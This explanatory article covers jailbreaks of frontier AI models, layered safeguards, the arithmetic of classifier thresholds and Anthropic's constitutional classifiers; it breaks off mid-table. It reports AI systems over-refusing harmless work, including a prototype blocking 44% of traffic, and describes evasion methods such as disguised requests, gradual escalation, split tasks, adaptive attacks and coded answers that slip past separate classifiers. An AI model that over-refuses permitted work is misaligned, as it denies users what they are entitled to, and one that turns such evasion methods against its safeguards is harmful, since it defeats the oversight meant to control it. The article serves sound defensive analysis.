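# Jailbreaks of frontier AI models and wider safety margins: what blocking more harmless requests buys in security

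## What a jailbreak is and how developers find and fix one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains something its developer meant to block. Jailbreaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because these models can do work that otherwise takes a rare specialist, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. Most people who want that kind of help have good reasons, but a few do not, so developers build safeguards to keep the most dangerous help from them.

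When somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix them to block that technique. Developers can also make the safeguards block requests more broadly, including many that are almost certainly harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get further past the safeguards before it reaches anything dangerous. Ordinary users have work blocked every day as a result, and people disagree about whether the added security is worth it. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models and whose choices are in question.

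### What counts as a jailbreak

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines jailbreaking as submitting prompts "designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content". People often use the word when only one part of that definition applies, either bypassing safeguards or producing harmful content. As a harmless analogy, if a film club runs a chatbot that may discuss any film but must never reveal an ending, a member who coaxes an ending out of it has jailbroken it.

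Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. An injection overrides a deployed application's instructions, and the overriding text can come from a web page or document that the application processes. *AttackEval* (2026) studies attacks that make an assistant depart from its set task, whereas the jailbreaking literature concerns content that breaks the model's own rules. If an online review contains a hidden instruction for the club's chatbot to recommend a particular cinema, and the chatbot does so, that is a prompt injection. The chatbot has not revealed an ending, and the member who asked about the review is the victim rather than the attacker.

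Some people also call it a jailbreak when a user gets a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. Anthropic treats this as out of scope for its security work and publishes its own system prompts.

Answers that the rules permitted all along are harder to sort. Many requests in cybersecurity and biology are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A search for flaws in a program, for example, can help its owner fix them or help an intruder exploit them. Anthropic therefore aims to block Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, from writing attack code and from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It prefers to let defenders use the model to find ordinary flaws. A screenshot of Fable 5 pointing out a bug proves very little unless the reader knows whether other widely available models would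 also have found the bug.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they give access to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates them into minor, narrow and universal ones. Suppose the film club's safeguards also block, as a precaution, any question about a film's last half hour. A member who gets past them with a cleverly worded question and learns who composed the closing music has found a minor jailbreak, because the answer spoils nothing. A narrow jailbreak is a trick that reveals the ending of one particular film and works for no other. A universal jailbreak is a single way of asking that reveals the ending of any film in the catalogue.

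Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary slightly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for such discoveries, asks for a technique that works across a wide range of prompts, whatever the question. In another document, Anthropic says it is most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. Breadth matters because causing serious harm often takes several steps, and an attacker whose technique works for only one of them gets stuck at the next. But Anthropic acknowledges that a single output could be serious enough to require a response by itself, such as one that reveals an unknown, critical flaw in software that a great many organisations run.

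Jailbreak techniques fall into a few broad families. Some disguise the purpose of a request, for instance as ordinary research. Others approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation, or split a task into pieces that each look innocent. Attackers can also use software that tries variations until one gets through.

### The layers of defence

Developers combine several safeguards and expect none of them to be enough alone, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers applying safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also uses the term "defence in depth" for the company's own safeguards.

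Developers first train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, which is called refusal training. The model sometimes declines harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. A more serious weakness for security is that the model may refuse a dangerous request when asked directly but answer it when the wording changes.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, put numbers on this. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiply these along a path and the result is the probability of one whole answer. The researchers wanted the total probability of all the harmful answers to a prompt *x*:

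H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every answer y, up to a fixed length, that a judge would label harmful.

Nobody can enumerate all the possible answers, so the researchers followed only the most likely branches. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When each model always chose its most likely next token, none gave a harmful answer, and a conventional test would have scored all four as equally safe. Yet harmful answers made up 0.004 of the probability for two Qwen models and 0.211 for a Mistral model, about fifty times as much. The researchers then wrapped the same requests in 18 known jailbreak templates. For three of the four models, every request produced a harmful answer with at least one template. Under the worst template, the harmful share rose to about 0.91 for the Qwen models, which had looked safer on direct requests, and 0.78 for the Mistral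 model. These are small models with no other protection, so the figures don't measure how often a frontier product fails. They do show why a developer cannot judge a model's security only by whether it refuses direct requests.

Developers therefore add a second layer, the safety classifier, which is a separate automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from written rules. In Anthropic's illustration, the rules allow college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of certain restricted chemicals. Because the classifier is separate from the model, talking the model out of its refusals does not switch the classifier off. Anthropic made this point in response to one public jailbreak claim, according to SecurityWeek. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (false positives)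 and sometimes let harmful ones through (missed attacks).

In an arrangement called fallback, the system passes a blocked request to a less capable model, which answers instead. At its launch, Fable 5 passed such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told users whenever this happened. Someone with an innocent question still gets an answer, though a weaker one, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model can offer.

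Access controls, the third layer, determine which safeguards apply to each user. Under vetted access, a developer loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

In the last layer, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic to look for jailbreaks and attempts at them. For its most capable models, it also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that extend over many requests. This monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would show and give the developer grounds to act before the attacker finishes, though it cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

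The survey *SoK* (2026), which sorts published defences by the stage at which they act, notes that attacks are easier to devise than defences because an attacker needs to find only one way through. Layered defences do not remove this imbalance, but they make an attack harder because it has to get past the model's training, the classifier and, if the attack is sustained, the monitoring.

### From discovery to repair

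Developers can start fixing a weakness once someone finds it, so they try to have friendly testers find it first. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Some red teams get extensive access. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with certain guardrails removed. It also let the testers see the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off some protections so that they could probe the others one at a time. Testers with that much help should find weaknesses faster than an outsider would, but an outsider could not always have found the same ones.

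Anthropic offers people outside the company up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Accepted participants get free use of a model with the current classifiers and a set of harmful questions that a winning technique must get the model to answer in detail. They must keep what they find confidential. In a separate bounty before the launch of Fable 5, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reported that they found two jailbreaks that each worked for a specific task, but no universal one.

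Developers also use automated attackers to test their own products. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker pursued a short hacking task for up to 400 turns of conversation, going back and trying again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, so success on them does not amount to a working cyberattack. Some findings also appear in public, when someone posts what they say is a jailbreak.

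Next the developer has to reproduce the finding, and some claims turn out to be wrong. SecurityWeek reported that after one researcher shared supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the others held only general information already in public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it was right to check both where the outputs came from and whether the information was already public. The second check concerns uplift, meaning what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available. How urgently a developer treats a finding depends heavily on uplift, as well as on how many tasks the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it.

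Developers fix a jailbreak mostly by training on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one round of retraining, though its purpose was to block less. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research. Fixing a jailbreak takes the same steps, with examples of the successful technique added to the training data. The data should also include variants of the technique, because a classifier trained on only one wording may fail to recognize the same idea in other words.

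Before release, the developer should also run the new classifier on harmless traffic, because a repair can easily make it block too many harmless requests. A classifier repaired in June 2026 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Why repairs do not finish the job

The 99% figure describes one technique. A classifier generalises unevenly from its training examples. It will probably block rewordings close to those examples, but it may miss a prompt that uses the same idea in phrasing the training data never covered. Developers can add that prompt to the training data once they know of it, but they cannot list every such prompt beforehand because a request can be phrased in endless ways. In dual-use fields, two people can also send exactly the same words for opposite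 reasons, and no amount of training on the words will let a classifier tell them apart.

Some kinds of attack last for years. In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) still wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a kind of attack that researchers described in 2023, though he thought the company's work on classifiers was relevant.

Anthropic says that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company has an interest in saying so, since it lowers the standard that others can hold it to, but the reasons above do not depend on its word and seem hard to answer. Anthropic instead aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

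### The safety margin

Developers cannot start fixing a jailbreak until someone reports or detects it, and it keeps working until the fix is in place. If an attacker finds it first and keeps quiet, it may keep working for a long time.

A safety margin is meant to cover some of that gap. It is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately sets a classifier to block. With a wide margin, the model answers only requests that look very clearly safe. This helps against undiscovered techniques, because many disguises make a dangerous request look only somewhat more innocent than it is. That may be enough to get an answer under a narrow margin, but under a wide one the disguised request still looks too dangerous. The jailbreaks that do succeed against a wide margin tend to be minor ones that recover something the attacker could have had anyway. Widening the margin does little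 against a technique that leaves the classifier unable to tell how dangerous a request is.

The film club's ban on questions about the last half hour was a safety margin. It made endings harder to extract, but it also turned away every member who only wanted to know about the music. The number of such members a club must turn away for each ending it protects depends on how often harmless questions look like attempts to learn the ending.

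## The arithmetic of a blocking threshold

A safety classifier scores each request on how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin, which stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Invented numbers are the easiest way to see how many more harmless requests are blocked for each extra attack stopped, because the real calculation needs figures that even the developer can only estimate, such as the number of undetected attacks.

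### One million requests

Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. Under setting A, the classifier blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Under setting B, which has a lower threshold, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 99 |
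| Attacks missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of all blocks that are mistaken | 91% | 99% |

Compared with setting A, setting B stops four more attacks and blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests, or 2,250 for each extra attack. Setting B can still look attractive in percentage terms because it answers 99% of harmless requests. Across everything it blocks, it averages only about 100 harmless requests per attack caught, but this average doesn't help in choosing between the two settings because setting A would have caught most of those attacks anyway.

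Even under setting A, a blocked request is probably harmless. The classifier blocks only one harmless request in a thousand, but there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one. Catching more attacks cannot change this much, since there are only 100 to catch. Even a classifier that caught every attack could block no more than about one harmless request in 10,000 if half of its blocks were to be correct.

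Engineers who build intrusion detectors, which watch computer systems for signs of a break-in, have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the data-mining detectors of that time never became viable because none got its false alarm rate below about one in a thousand, the same rate as setting A. An intrusion detector's false alarms usually go to an analyst who can dismiss them, whereas a classifier that blocks requests automatically affects users directly when it makes a mistake.

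### The break-even rule

Whether 2,250 harmless requests is too high a price depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the average cost of a missed attack and H the average cost of blocking a harmless request. Lowering the threshold pays when

M × (extra attacks stopped) > H × (extra harmless requests blocked).

Moving from setting A to setting B is worthwhile if M, the average damage from a missed attack, is more than 2,250 times H, the cost of a mistaken block. If a mistaken block wastes two dollars' worth of somebody's time, M must be more than $4,500.

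Both averages are easy to get wrong. M covers all missed attacks, including those that add no harm because the attacker fails at a later step or could have got the same answer from another model. H depends on what happens after the block. Falling back to a weaker model is less harmful than refusing outright, but a block in the middle of a long task may still waste hours. H probably also rises as blocks become more common, since a user blocked five times a day is more likely to leave than one blocked once a year.

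The general form of the rule comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists later applied to human judgement. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), give a formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. With H and M as above, it is

best slope = (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (H ÷ M).

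The slope is how many percentage points the catch rate gains for each point added to the false positive rate. It usually falls as the threshold comes down, and the developer should stop lowering the threshold when the slope reaches the best value. (In the original formula, H and M also include the benefits of deciding correctly.) Between A and B, the catch rate rises by 4 points and the false positive rate by 0.9, a slope of about 4.4. With 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one, that slope justifies moving from A to B only if M is at least 2,250 times H, the same answer as before.

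The first factor in the formula is easy to forget. Swets and colleagues describe a breast cancer test that, at a strict threshold, finds 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a more lenient threshold, it finds 95 and falsely alarms 50. If one woman in 100 had the disease, the lenient threshold would add 198 false alarms for each extra cancer found, not the two you would get by dividing 30 by 15, because there would be 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer. Many people would accept that many false alarms to find one more cancer, but they should know the number when they decide.

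*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Google DeepMind researchers trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, in work that informed a deployed safeguard. To set each threshold, the researchers had to decide how much each kind of error mattered. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for mistakes on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for mistakes on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

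The researchers weighted the rate of blocked harmless requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks because real attacks are very rare. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the invented example, weights of 50 and 5 would mean treating one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one mistaken block. A developer with those priorities would choose setting A, because setting B makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 2,250 times as bad. The weight of 2 is harder on people who work in security, since mistakes on their questions hardly count.

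### Where the scores overlap

Settings A and B don't show how a classifier's scores produce those percentages. In the standard model from signal detection theory, the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests form another bell curve centered on a higher value. Where the curves overlap, no threshold can separate the two groups.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. With the threshold at 2, the classifier misses 15.9% of attacks and blocks 2.3% of harmless requests. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces missed attacks to 2.3% but raises blocked harmless requests to 15.9%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the lower threshold blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests for each extra attack it stops, which is a poor trade unless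 a missed attack does very serious harm.

Now suppose someone finds a jailbreak that makes every harmful request look more innocent, lowering its score by 1. The classifier then misses 50% of these attacks at the threshold of 2 and 15.9% at the threshold of 1. The case for a wider margin is that a developer who already has one is as safe after the jailbreak as a developer with the narrow margin was before it. If all the attackers use the jailbreak, the wider margin also blocks fewer harmless requests for each extra attack it stops, about 4,000 instead of about 10,000, because many more attacks now score between 1 and 2. But it blocks extra harmless requests every day, whether or not anyone ever finds such a jailbreak.

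A jailbreak that lowers attacks' scores by 3 makes the margin useless, because attacks then have the same distribution of scores as harmless requests. At the threshold of 1, the classifier blocks 15.9% of both, which is no better than blocking requests at random.

Improving the classifier would help more than widening the margin. If retraining raised the centre of the harmful scores to 4, a threshold of 2 would miss 2.3% of harmful requests and block 2.3% of harmless ones. Against the jailbreak that lowers scores by 1, the new classifier would miss 15.9% of attacks, the same as the old one with its wide margin, but it would block only a seventh as many harmless requests. Swets and colleagues likewise separate accuracy, which depends on how much the two curves overlap, from the choice of threshold. A developer can move a threshold straight away, but a better classifier takes research and new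 training data. A wide margin therefore makes most sense as a stopgap, since it blocks many harmless requests that an improved classifier would allow.

The same model gives the best threshold for any assumed cost. The slope at a threshold equals the height of the harmful curve there divided by the height of the harmless one, which for these two curves is e^(3t − 4.5) at threshold t. Setting this equal to the best slope gives

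t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln(9,999 × H ÷ M).

| Cost of a missed attack, in mistaken blocks | Best threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.04 | 51% | 0.1% |

Each tenfold rise in the assumed harm lowers the best threshold by about 0.77, and in the last row the best threshold blocks half of all harmless requests. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it accepted many false positives in biology because misuse there "could potentially be catastrophic". But nobody can measure the average harm from a catastrophe that has not happened, so a developer who is free to choose M can justify almost any threshold.

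Real scores are also less tidy than bell curves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built a detector that reads a model's internal signals. They reported that, on one small open model, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, then tried the detector on prompts from real users. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the model. The researchers had set those thresholds on curated instructions, which tend to score lower than real users' prompts. When they reset the threshold on real prompts to bring false positives back to about 5%, the average detection rate on one model fell from 96.5% to 57%.

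On that model, the scores for one family of attacks did not follow a bell curve. The detector scored a random attack from this family above a random harmless prompt 94% of the time. Two equally wide bell curves that far apart would give a catch rate of about 73% at a false positive rate of 5.4%, but the detector caught only 11%. At a slightly lower threshold, which raised the false positive rate to 7.6%, it caught all of the attacks. The 89% it had missed must have scored in a narrow band just below the old threshold. A slightly wider margin can therefore greatly improve detection of one technique without improving detection of another, so developers have to test each technique at the threshold they use.

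### Attackers who try again

An attacker whose first request fails can send another. If every try has the same chance m of getting through, whatever happened to the earlier ones, an attacker needs 1/m tries on average for each success. That makes 20 tries at setting A's miss rate of 5%, and 100 at setting B's rate of 1%. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

After 20 tries, an attacker's chance of at least one success is 64% under setting A and 18% under setting B. After 100 tries, it is 99% and 63%. Setting B makes the attacker do five times as much work, but it does not keep a patient attacker out. The extra work is a serious obstacle if each try takes an hour, but trivial if a program can send one every second.

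Real tries are not independent, partly because some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. In an extreme case, 5 requests in 100 would always get through and the other 95 never would. The miss rate would still be 5%, but trying again would achieve nothing. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested five small open models with up to 10,000 variations of each harmful request and found a milder version of this pattern, in which the chance of success per try differed widely between requests. With such differences, fewer requests get through after many tries than the formula predicts from the average chance. Biroli also found that success did not follow the simple power law that earlier researchers had reported, so extrapolating from a short test to a long attack requires care.

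Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the formula too optimistic for the defender. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Original evaluations of most of the defences found attack success rates near zero, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defences against prompt injection let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, the same miss rate as setting B, but over 95% of the adapted ones. In the bell-curve picture, an adaptive attacker keeps lowering the scores of harmful requests until they pass.

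The researchers assumed large computing budgets and asked whether a defence could fail, without measuring the resources an attack would require. Their results therefore do not show how many tries an attacker would need against a commercial product with several layers of defence, but they do show that a miss rate measured on known attacks can be a large underestimate. Kramár and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

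All of this assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose instead that each blocked try carries a 10% chance of a ban, another invented figure. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

m ÷ (m + 0.1 × (1 − m)),

or about 34% under setting A and 9% under setting B. An attacker would need about three accounts per success under A and eleven under B. If each account requires an identity check, finding eleven may be harder than sending a hundred requests.

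The same policy would be intolerable for everyone else. Setting B blocks about 10,000 harmless requests in a million, so if each block carried a 10% chance of a ban, roughly 1,000 harmless requests would lead to bans, compared with only about ten harmful ones. A developer therefore has to look for repeated suspicious behaviour before it bans anybody. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that first suspends an account showing such behaviour temporarily, then warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue.

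Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how long they delay an attacker. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered while the developer records how long it takes and adds time for each ban they would have received. E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests answered. An attacker who would have had those answers by time t without safeguards now has them at t + E(r). The developer then estimates how many attackers would give up before that point, and multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage from each success. This method converts tries, bans and identity checks into delays, so the developer can compare a wider margin with, say, stricter checks on new accounts.

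The method works best for harms that take weeks of work and many answers. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is hard to make such a safety case where a few requests are enough to do great harm. Bans come too late there, and the miss rate on the first few tries matters most. The method is also weaker when jailbreaks are shared. If one person makes the hundred tries needed to find a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, everyone else may get through on the first. In a simulation Clymer and colleagues ran with example numbers, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit after such a jailbreak appeared. That would leave time for a repair, but only because the simulated attackers needed a long time to finish their work.

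### Two ways to widen a margin

A developer can widen a safety margin by lowering the threshold or by adding topics to the list the classifier should block. The film club could set its chatbot to refuse whenever there is even a slight chance that a member is trying to learn how a film ends, or it could ban every question about a film's last half hour.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as writing attack code, even for an authorised test; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign use, such as debugging. The classifier is meant to block the first two categories. Its threshold is low enough that it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

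Lowering the threshold blocks more of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. Users cannot easily predict these blocks, but they can sometimes avoid one by rewording the question. Adding a topic to the blocked list affects everyone who works on that topic, and rewording an honest question does not help them. However, attackers gain nothing by disguising a forbidden request as a question on a neighbouring topic if the classifier blocks that topic too.

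The two methods have different effects on the reported error rates. Suppose that 5,000 of the million requests concern one dual-use topic and that one of them comes from an attacker. If the developer adds the topic to the list, the classifier blocks 4,999 legitimate requests to stop one attack, a worse ratio than setting B's 2,250 to one. Yet a developer that counts only unintended blocks as false positives will report no increase, since the rules call for these blocks. The reported rate may fall if the classifier used to block some of those requests by mistake. When the developer later takes the topic off the list, any remaining blocks count as false positives, so the reported rate can rise even though the classifier blocks fewer legitimate requests.

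## Constitutional classifiers: fewer jailbreaks and fewer harmless refusals

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are probably the best-documented attempt to improve a classifier rather than just move its threshold. They are named after the "constitution", the written rules on which their training data is based. Anthropic described a first generation in January 2025 and a second in January 2026. Both guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

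### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic later used for Fable 5's biology classifier. Staff first write the rules in ordinary English. The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and they list dozens of subjects to allow, from soap-making to battery chemistry. Some of the allowed subjects are crimes, such as making a fake ID, because the classifier has to learn to detect chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general. The model's own refusal training should handle those other crimes.

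The researchers then turned the rules into examples by having a language model trained to answer anything, however harmful, write requests and answers in every category. Another model filtered out any accidental refusals. To add variety, they translated and reworded the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. For an early prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks, but they dropped this step from a later version because the "harmless" examples it produced were too close to the forbidden categories.

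Finally, the researchers trained two existing language models further on these examples, mixed with ordinary harmless text. One became the input classifier, which reads the user's request. It also learned to block attempts to set up a code in which the model could give a disguised answer. The other became the output classifier, which reads the answer while the model is writing it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. But in a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained something harmful when the classifier cut them off.

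The list of allowed subjects matters for security as well as convenience. Adding training examples generated from it improved the classifiers' robustness to attack by more than 40%. The researchers set their thresholds by capping the share of harmless requests the classifier may block. If training on harmless examples reduces the scores of harmless requests, they can lower the threshold without exceeding the cap, and the classifier catches more attacks.

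### The prototype that blocked 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the whole range of CBRN questions. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. One initially appeared to pass, but the researchers found that it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

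The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. This makes the bounty result much less impressive, because almost any classifier will resist attack if it is allowed to block nearly half of all traffic.

The researchers' next step provides better evidence. They kept the CBRN rules but allowed more subjects, added training data and variants, and reset the thresholds. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74%. They then replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty. About 14% had succeeded against the model with only its own refusal training. The prototype had cut this to 0.5%, and the improved classifiers cut it further.

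In the bell-curve model, reducing false positives from 44% to 1.74% without missing more attacks requires moving the two curves about two standard deviations further apart, which is a very large improvement in telling attacks from harmless requests. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the participants had designed their attacks to beat the prototype and nobody had yet adapted any to the new classifiers.

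### The first generation's published figures

The best-known figures come from a version that guarded only against chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports testing it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which used many of the most effective techniques then known. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

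The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was not statistically significant, and the true increase could have been close to zero or noticeably higher.

An average over all traffic also hides which users are blocked most often. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A chemist could therefore be blocked regularly while most users never noticed the classifiers. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry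 knowledge needed to distinguish advanced work from dangerous work.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's jailbreak to be borderline universal. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after getting through seven questions, participants needed at least three hours for the last.

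A real attacker would have had a harder time in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also did not fix the classifiers during the week, although it could have.

Anthropic deployed different classifiers in its products from the ones that people had attacked in public. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says that the deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be less robust. Part of the improvement for users may therefore have come from accepting weaker security. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year, Anthropic said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and halved them since May. It also let users continue a blocked conversation with an older model, Sonnet 4.

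### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the first generation's use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer by making each look harmless by itself. Suppose a member of the film club gets the chatbot to call every character by the name of a vegetable. Only someone who has also read the request can tell that the answer "The leek did it" gives away the ending.

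Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its request. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that each design refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Paid testers then looked for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate fell by about half. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

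On production traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the older design. Both kinds of error roughly halved. However, the new classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair because it used a larger model to check the answers.

### A cheap first stage

Most traffic is plainly harmless and doesn't need a large classifier. Engineers have long handled such problems with a cascade, in which a detector that uses little computation dismisses the obvious cases and passes the rest to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues trace the approach to 2001 work on recognising objects in images. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers, and the smaller one passed about 10% of traffic to the larger. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4.

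They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a very simple detector that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes text. At each token *t*, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b,

where a(t) is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w the list of weights and b a constant. During training, the researchers averaged this score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not raise the alarm by itself, and converted the average, z̄(t), into a probability.

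Training such a probe is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may start with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating those as innocent. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token by

e^z̄(t) ÷ (the sum of e^z̄ over all tokens in the exchange),

which gives most of the weight to the tokens where the probe is most suspicious. In a harmful exchange, the probe can stay calm through the opening as long as it becomes confident later. In a harmless one, a single confident alarm costs it dearly, as it should, because in use that alarm could interrupt somebody's work.

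The probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for one open model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining their scores works better than using either alone. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

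In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score (weighted 55%) with that of a stronger exchange classifier (45%). The system refused only 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged exchanges ended in a refusal. The first stage thus has a wide safety margin that users hardly notice, since a false alarm there uses a little more computing but doesn't interrupt anyone. The second stage can't stop an attack that the probe fails to flag, because only flagged exchanges reach it.

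Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in all:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Production queries refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
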